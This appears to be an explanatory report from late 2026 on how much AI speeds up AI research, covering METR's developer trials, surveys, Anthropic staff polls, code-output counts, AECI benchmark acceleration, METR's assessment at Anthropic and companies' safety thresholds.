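A researcher can't do the same project for the first time both with and without AI, so every estimate of uplift needs a substitute for the case that wasn't observed. A randomised trial uses a comparison group of tasks or people assigned at random. Survey respondents have to imagine what they would have done without AI. Counts of code and delegated work are weaker evidence still, because they compare a company's output with its own past, when much else was different.

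Studies with weaker designs tend to produce larger estimates. Trials that compared work with and without AI have found anything from a 19% slowdown to a modest speedup, while Anthropic's staff have reported getting up to 12 times as much done. Some of this gap is due to timing, because the trials used tools from 2025, whereas the staff who reported the twelvefold figure were using an unreleased model in October 2026.

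### Trials with and without AI

In a METR trial run between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The developers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

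The slowdown is weak evidence about uplift now, since it involved early-2025 tools and developers who knew their own software very well. The developers' mistaken beliefs about how the tools affected their speed matter more for interpreting later evidence, because most of that evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported these results:

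| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than in the raw results, because developers avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

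A trial can miss a substantial speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to one hour each. The total falls from 100 hours to 73, so the developer works almost 1.4 times as fast. If they submit only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no speedup.

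METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. One developer never finished any of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers matter. It estimates an overall speedup of 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions chosen to lean high. Even 20% is far below what people report in surveys, though it depends on guesses about people and tasks that were never in the data. METR concluded in its progress report that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

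### Comparing one model with another

People who refuse to work without AI may still agree to work with an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot based on this idea. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (gave an already trained model further training).

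People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. METR chose the tasks, so participants couldn't hold any back, and no one had to work without AI.

The 1.8 figure is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it excludes any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 added nothing, the total speedup would be 1.8 times.

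Measuring speedup by the time taken to reach a fixed result can also make a small advantage look large. Suppose the Opus 4.6 users cut the script's running time by 50% in their first four hours and by only another five percentage points in the next four. A group that achieved a 55% cut in four hours would count as twice as fast, although its script was only slightly better at that point. The task was also easy to check, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. A similar comparison on work that is harder to check would be better evidence about research as a whole. METR published the pilot as an unpolished research note.

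### What technical workers report

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

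Gains in speed and value differ because people take on new work once AI makes it quick to do. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours. They spend the other 20 hours on dashboards and extra analyses that would have taken 200 hours without AI but are worth as much as one normal week's work. They could truthfully report a sixfold gain in speed, because they did 240 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, but the value of their week's work has only doubled.

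METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI could replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced that month without AI. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced half the value in one. The answers to the first and third questions were noticeably inconsistent, which suggests many respondents were guessing.

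There are other reasons to doubt these estimates. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have corrected for a real bias or overcorrected.

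Respondents also answered the same question about past and future dates. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's trial, which was running in March 2025, found a slowdown, though among different people doing different work.

The trial offers a crude way to correct self-reported speedups. Its participants thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so participants overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the median answer for March 2026, a twofold speedup, by 1.5 gives about 1.3. But people have had much more practice with AI since the trial, and nobody knows whether this has improved their judgement.

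### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its employees about AI several times, and their answers have risen quickly.

| Survey or poll | Respondents | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| System card survey | Fewer than 20 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| Poll on Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | Median about 4 times |
| Reports on Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Informal | About 6 times |
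| Polls on an unreleased model, October 2026 | Informal | About 12 times |

In the 2025 survey, Anthropic employees also said they used Claude in 60% of their work. The second result comes from a system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. A commenter on wunan's post about it on the forum LessWrong said they would be surprised if the true gain were more than 50%. METR (2026) pointed out in July that the company had urged great caution in interpreting the fourfold figure when reporting it.

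The last two rows come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR drew the twelvefold figure from interviews and informal Slack polls, and that it was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the poll answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

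A few very large answers can also raise an average well above what most people report. If nine people report a fourfold gain and one reports an 84-fold gain, the mean is 12-fold. The earlier system card survey was less skewed, but its mean was still well above its median.

METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents compare the time their current tasks take with the time those tasks would take without AI. That comparison gives the researcher with the dashboards a sixfold gain. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more objectively than the employees themselves.

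The rise from 1.5 to 12 is harder to dismiss than any single figure. If Anthropic's staff always overestimated their speedup by the same factor, it would still have grown eightfold. But the questions, the respondents and the work changed between surveys, and the share of low-effort extra tasks probably grew as AI improved, which would inflate the later answers more than the earlier ones.

### A survey used to rule out danger

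Anthropic has also relied on a staff survey to judge whether a model could automate AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, based largely on answers from 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in Anthropic's survey question. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's opening lines told employees that the company would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

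Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, but did not ask the employees who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, basing this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

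### Counting code and delegated work

Records of work don't rely on people's memories, but someone still has to decide what to count. The main published figures come from the AI companies themselves.

| Measure | What it counts | Who measured or rated it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
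| Code output | Merged code per contributor per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | AI R&D work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Anthropic's own models | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Research intern | Ability to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction | OpenAI | Goal met by September 2026 |

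The share of code that AI writes is not a measure of how much faster engineers work. If engineers ask Claude for code they would otherwise have typed, and spend the time saved checking it, Claude's share could reach 80% with no gain in output. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. Code can be well written and still matter little to the research. This weakens one reader's objection that, because engineers are responsible for what they merge, the quality of merged code would have to fall a long way for Redwood's guess to be right.

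Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads, introduced in a September 2026 post, comes closer to measuring research. But it is still a share, so it can rise because people add work for AI to do. Suppose a team has 100 projects, all led by people, and counts each project equally. If it starts 35 more that were not worth doing before, and Claude leads all of them, Claude's share rises from zero to 26%, although people still lead 100 projects.

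Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which makes it easy to rate a large amount of work but adds another source of error. A newer model might judge the same project differently, so the company would need to rate old and new work with the same model and have people check a sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam largely leaves Anthropic's data out of his argument because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

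Two points are also too few to show where the index is heading. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 51% in February 2027 and 76% that August. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one through the same two points would reach about 92% in February 2027. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. There is some reason for caution, since staff told METR in the autumn that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

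OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern does not establish how much help the system needs. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The effect on uplift depends on how long each intervention takes. On a six-hour task, two hours of debugging uses up a third of the time saved, while a two-minute clarification hardly reduces it.

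### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies about uplift. In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Kwa (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work at everything, without AI, to get as much done as they now do with it. He starts with a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

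*Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code they produce, *N* is the amount of other work they do, and β is the share of their time that coding took before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive.

If half of a researcher's work is coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work, gives an overall speedup of only 1.8 times. With that mix, even if coding took no time, a researcher could only double their output of code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic's figure is far above that limit, so either the mix has changed or much of the code does not count.

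Researchers might also find it easier or harder to replace other work with code than the formula implies. Kwa allows for this by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. For each value, he calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming that they divide their time in the most productive way.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
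|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When code output rises eightfold, the estimated uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and more on everything else, so coding must have become far faster to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. The two effects almost cancel when output has risen by about *e*², or 7.4 times, which explains the title. Anthropic's figure was close to this by coincidence. Had code output risen 20-fold, lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 would have cut the estimate from 4.5 to 3.4.

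The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. When σ is 1, producing eight times as much code implies an uplift above 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of researchers' time. At 30% the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa accounts for this, his estimates fall to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If the factor at Anthropic were 1.8, its real code output would have risen only 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1.

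Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 8 times two quarters later. He thinks the models' code did not become that much wordier in six months. He is less willing to rule out an increase in code that hardly matters, and gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. People may also write more code because AI has made it fun.

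Kwa's own estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much trust in one number. Rush argues that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines as necessary and half of the code has very little value, real output has grown only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Help with reading, writing and analysis would raise the total. If AI made this other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.8 would become 3.2.

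Kwa then converts uplift into research speed, using a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt in which speed rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. An uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress.

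By the same rule, the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October would make research almost four times as fast, whereas METR found that the pace of capability progress had only roughly doubled. The exponents are rough, and harder problems could offset part of the extra speed, but the doubling fits an uplift of 3 or 4 better than one of 12. The evidence suggests that AI made Anthropic's researchers perhaps two to three times as productive by mid-2026 and probably more by the autumn. Most people elsewhere probably gained less because they lack the company's unreleased models and computing power.

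### What each scenario predicts

| Scenario | Uplift as new models appear |
|---|---|
| Stalled | Levels off, or keeps rising while chips or electricity run short |
| On-trend | Keeps rising, but harder problems absorb the gains |
| Accelerated | Rises, then levels off when the remaining human work sets the limit |
| Self-sustaining | Keeps rising, including on the choice of questions and experiments |

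An uplift of two or three is consistent with every row of the table, so more evidence for it would do little to distinguish the scenarios. A low result would be more informative. If a good trial inside Anthropic found an uplift of only 1.2, Greenblatt's rule would imply that AI had made research about 11% faster. AI could then hardly be the main cause of a doubling in the pace of research, and self-sustaining progress would look much further away.

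Anthropic could run such a trial without taking AI away from anyone. It could give randomly chosen teams each new model several weeks before the others, then have managers who did not know which teams had the model judge the value of the teams' work. If every new model added about as much as the last, uplift would be growing steadily. If each model added more than the last, on work that includes deciding what to study, that would be evidence for the self-sustaining scenario.

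## Is AI progress itself speeding up, and is AI the cause?

If AI makes researchers more productive, the models they build should improve faster than earlier ones did. Anthropic's models seem to have done so. In its November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's test scores support the doubling, though the best public models show no similar change since 2024. The evidence that AI caused the doubling is weaker, and outsiders can't see most of it.

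### How test scores become a rate of progress

To combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply scores on a test rise once models become good enough for it. Epoch AI chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit models' actual scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

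Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1. A model with 140 points would score 27%, one with 160 would score 73% and one with 180 would score 95%. This test can hardly distinguish between models above 180 points, but a harder test can. Scores from models that have taken both tests show how much harder the second one is.

On this test, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.7, whether the model starts from 140 points or 170. But ten points may be harder to gain, or more useful to researchers, at one level than at another. So twice as many points per year does not necessarily mean twice as much progress in any other sense.

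Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, so METR's ratio implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

### Faster than when?

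Public AI progress, as measured by Epoch AI's index, is almost twice as fast as it was in 2023 but about as fast as it was in 2025. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and the pace has hardly changed since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 points a year over the previous two years. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

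METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so the doubling it found is in addition to most of that earlier change. Until October 2025, Anthropic's models improved about as fast as the best public models. Since then, they have improved nearly twice as fast.

A company's score can rise faster than the best public score for a while because the company is catching up. If it starts ten points behind and draws level within a year, while the best public score rises by 15, it gains 25 points, perhaps partly by learning what its competitors already knew. Similarly, METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal growth would look like acceleration.

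When METR repeated its calculation with models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. METR offers two explanations, and the public data can't settle which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores could be more reliable.

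### Which models should count?

The answer also depends on which models go into the calculation. Epoch AI tested this by preparing its public data in four ways. One version included only models that beat every earlier one, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score, one by carrying forward the best score so far and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

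The straight lines correct for changes in how often companies release models. Suppose a company starts releasing four 3-point improvements a year instead of one 12-point improvement. Its best public model is now closer to its latest research, so carrying scores forward would show a burst of progress even if the research had not sped up. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions.

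Counting unreleased models changes the result for Anthropic. On 14 August, the company disclosed the unreleased Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. METR's data also included Models 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

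Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The results from public models alone could also be explained by a single large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Zvi argues that the internal models rule this out.

Model 2 alone could not have made much difference. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts its lead at 1.5 AECI points, which Anthropic equated with about a month of progress. At 29 points a year, the same lead would be less than three weeks. The time gap between public and internal models therefore depends on the trend that the internal models are supposed to reveal.

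Any estimate of the pace of progress that combines public and internal models also needs to use the same kind of date for both. Suppose a company releases each model three months after training it. One model finishes training in March with 160 points and comes out in June, and the next finishes training in September with 170. The company gained ten points in six months, but using the release date for the old model and the training date for the new one would make the gain appear to have taken three.

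### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and received internal data that outsiders rarely see. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in training efficiency, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also supplied its own analyses of unresolved questions, as well as documents about research AI had done autonomously. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

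METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. It published its conclusions on 5 November:

| Question | METR's answer | METR's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are AECI scores growing? | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| How fast are abilities improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice the earlier rate | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
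| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A majority, perhaps 80% | Substantial uncertainty |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | Confident |
| Will a bottleneck stop further progress within 12 months? | METR saw no evidence of one | Not confident |

The answer about overall abilities is the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the project, though some disagreed. The team had reason to expect a different result, because if advances get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, a large acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Zvi notes that the team had not expected to find one. Their change of mind makes the conclusion more persuasive, because it suggests they saw strong evidence.

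Readers can't examine most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's roughly 100-page report. The agreement let METR disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for specific techniques, but it applies less clearly to every summary figure. Figures such as the growth in staff or in spending on AI agents would help outsiders judge what caused the acceleration.

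Commercial pressure to exaggerate doesn't explain the finding well. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

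### How solid is the doubling?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for random variation but assumes that METR chose a suitable method. When METR varied the models, dates and statistical method, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 times the earlier pace, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 summarizes the uncertainty better than the statistical interval.

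It is also hard to tell a steady rise from a single jump over only a year. Fifteen points of ordinary progress plus a single jump of 14 would add the same 29 points as a doubled pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written no later than May 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd warned that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power. METR, which had data on training compute that Todd lacked, is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

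The scores since Mythos are more informative, because if Mythos had been only a one-off jump, growth would then have returned to its old rate. dprkay finds that it did not. The data fit well if Mythos was a jump and later models improved at 1.63 times the old pace. That would be a substantial acceleration, though smaller than METR's estimate, and it would give a lower forecast for next year because a one-off jump adds nothing to later growth.

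METR lists several reasons why its estimate might be too high. Factors other than AI may have helped Anthropic more than METR realised, and the company's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. AECI also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so the models' ability to do open-ended research may have grown less. The data on real work that Naam cites also suggest that AECI overstates progress, but they come from OpenAI and Google, so we can't use them to measure the overstatement at Anthropic.

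METR also gives three reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, which an average over the year would partly hide. AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Automating more research could also speed up progress further, but this is mainly a reason to expect a faster pace in 2027 and only weak evidence that METR underestimated the pace in October 2026.

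Anthropic's measured progress has likely sped up, probably to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier pace. The main reasons for an estimate below METR's central one are the result for all developers and the possible jump at Mythos. The evidence for open-ended research is much weaker, because neither AECI nor the public tests measure it well.

### How much of it did AI cause?

Scores can show that progress sped up without showing why. Attributing the speedup to AI requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have improved in the same year without it. Nobody can observe that pace, and it may differ from the earlier one because researchers might have made other discoveries or found that each advance had become harder.

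If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase (METR's guess), progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 / 1.2). The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Pace compared with before | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
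| 1.3 times | 1.1 times as fast as without AI | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3 times |

AI's effect could also be larger than the acceleration. For example, progress might have doubled in pace even though research had become harder. If it would have slowed to 0.8 times its old pace without AI, then AI made it 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the on-trend scenario, AI could be speeding up research a great deal without any acceleration in the scores, because its effect would only offset the growing difficulty.

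METR's most useful evidence about the cause is that training compute did not start to grow faster. Faster compute growth would have been the simplest explanation other than AI, but others remain, including better data, more researchers, more computing power for experiments, and new ideas that people had without much help from AI.

Interviews and surveys are consistent with the view that AI doubled the pace, and Anthropic's code output provides a rough independent check. By Greenblatt's rule, AI would have to make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive to produce a speedup of 1.7 times. That is in the middle of the range estimated from the code output for mid-2026, so the code output is consistent with METR's guess.

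The timing makes it harder to argue that AI was the main cause throughout. The acceleration began around October 2025, when AI helped researchers much less than it does now. Better research also takes months to lead to a better model, so the models of late 2025 benefited mostly from work done even earlier. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role at that time, and thinks AI's share has grown since.

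Anthropic at first explained the change in a similar way. In the spring, it reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AECI scores had begun to rise 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, according to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*. The company attributed this to advances by human researchers and thought that a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress, because of diminishing returns. If Anthropic was right, human discoveries caused part of the acceleration that METR measured over the whole year.

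Both accounts could be true. People may have found better training methods in 2025, and AI may have sustained the faster pace as those gains began to run out. But the scores would look much the same if the human discoveries were still producing gains in October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. The unpublished evidence may be stronger, since METR had access to records of which staff and improvements had contributed to progress.

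If AI is good enough to speed up AI research, it should speed up other research too, so evidence from outside AI companies could help. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, looks for this effect in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their advantage over AECI is that they count results rather than test scores, and AI companies do not control most of them.

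Discovery rates are also hard to interpret. If people report 50% more software flaws in a year, AI may have made each search more productive, or more people may have searched because AI made it easier. The new discoveries could also be less important than the old ones. Conversely, AI might greatly speed up research at Anthropic before mathematicians elsewhere have access to the same models. A sharp rise in discoveries would be good evidence that AI can speed up research, but a flat rate would be only weak evidence against a speedup at a company with better models and far more computing power.

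Anthropic could provide better evidence by comparing its own teams. If AI is the main cause, progress should have sped up more in the areas of research that use AI most than in those that still depend mainly on people, and the speedup should have come after AI was adopted. METR could check this comparison without publishing the techniques involved.

### Have companies crossed their own thresholds?

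AI companies have promised extra precautions if AI speeds up research too much, so small differences in these estimates can matter. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its models had begun to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests.

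The private version's estimate was closer to the threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the technology writer Markus Brinsa describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

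In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the later assessment, writing in a comment quoted by Zvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

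Some of the disagreement comes from the two sides using different baselines. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Someone comparing 2026 with the past could then say that the company had reached the threshold, while someone comparing it with a world without AI could say that it had not. Anthropic could avoid this by stating which baseline applies to the threshold.

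Other companies' thresholds differ more than their similar names suggest. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two levels for AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set two for machine-learning research.

| Company and level | What AI must do | Speedup required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compress two years of progress into one | 2 times |
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | None stated |
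| OpenAI, Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times, for the second test |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially speed up AI progress compared with historical rates | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | None stated |

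A company with METR's estimated doubling would be at Anthropic's threshold but far below the speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. It might also have reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level, depending on what counts as substantial. A company could reach OpenAI's High level well before any measurable acceleration, because that level describes the help researchers get rather than the progress they make. OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern suggests the company is approaching this level, though an intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer the level describes.

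Google DeepMind also sets alert levels below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches them. The same approach makes sense for the pace of progress, which nobody can measure precisely. METR's interval for AECI extends well above and below two, so Anthropic could be past its threshold without being able to prove it. Waiting for proof would probably mean acting late, so a company could take precautions once it can no longer show that it is below the threshold.

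McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish an analysis within weeks of the pace of its progress and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold. The analysis would be most useful if it separated the overall pace from AI's contribution and gave a range for each.

### What should happen next year?

The following table starts from a pace of 29 AECI points a year. The on-trend scenario assumes that Anthropic returns to the pace it had before October 2025. The stalled and self-sustaining scenarios use invented rates. The pace falls to 6 points a year in the stalled scenario and rises by a quarter every six months in the self-sustaining one.

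| Scenario | AECI gain over the next year | Pace at the end of the year | What public models would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | About 8 points | 6 points a year | A short rise as companies release their internal models, then little progress |
| On-trend | 15 points | 15 points a year | A short rise, then roughly the pace of 2025 |
| Accelerated | 29 points | 29 points a year | A lasting rise above the pace of 2025 |
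| Self-sustaining | About 41 points | 45 points a year | A rise that keeps getting steeper, unless companies hold back their best models |

A year of data should be enough to distinguish accelerated progress from on-trend progress, but probably not from self-sustaining progress. METR's interval for the past year corresponds to roughly 23 to 43 points. If next year's data are equally noisy and the underlying rate is a steady 29 points a year, a gain of 15 points would be hard to explain, but a gain of 41 could be chance. Measurements may also get worse, since Kinniment and colleagues found in METR's later assessment of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

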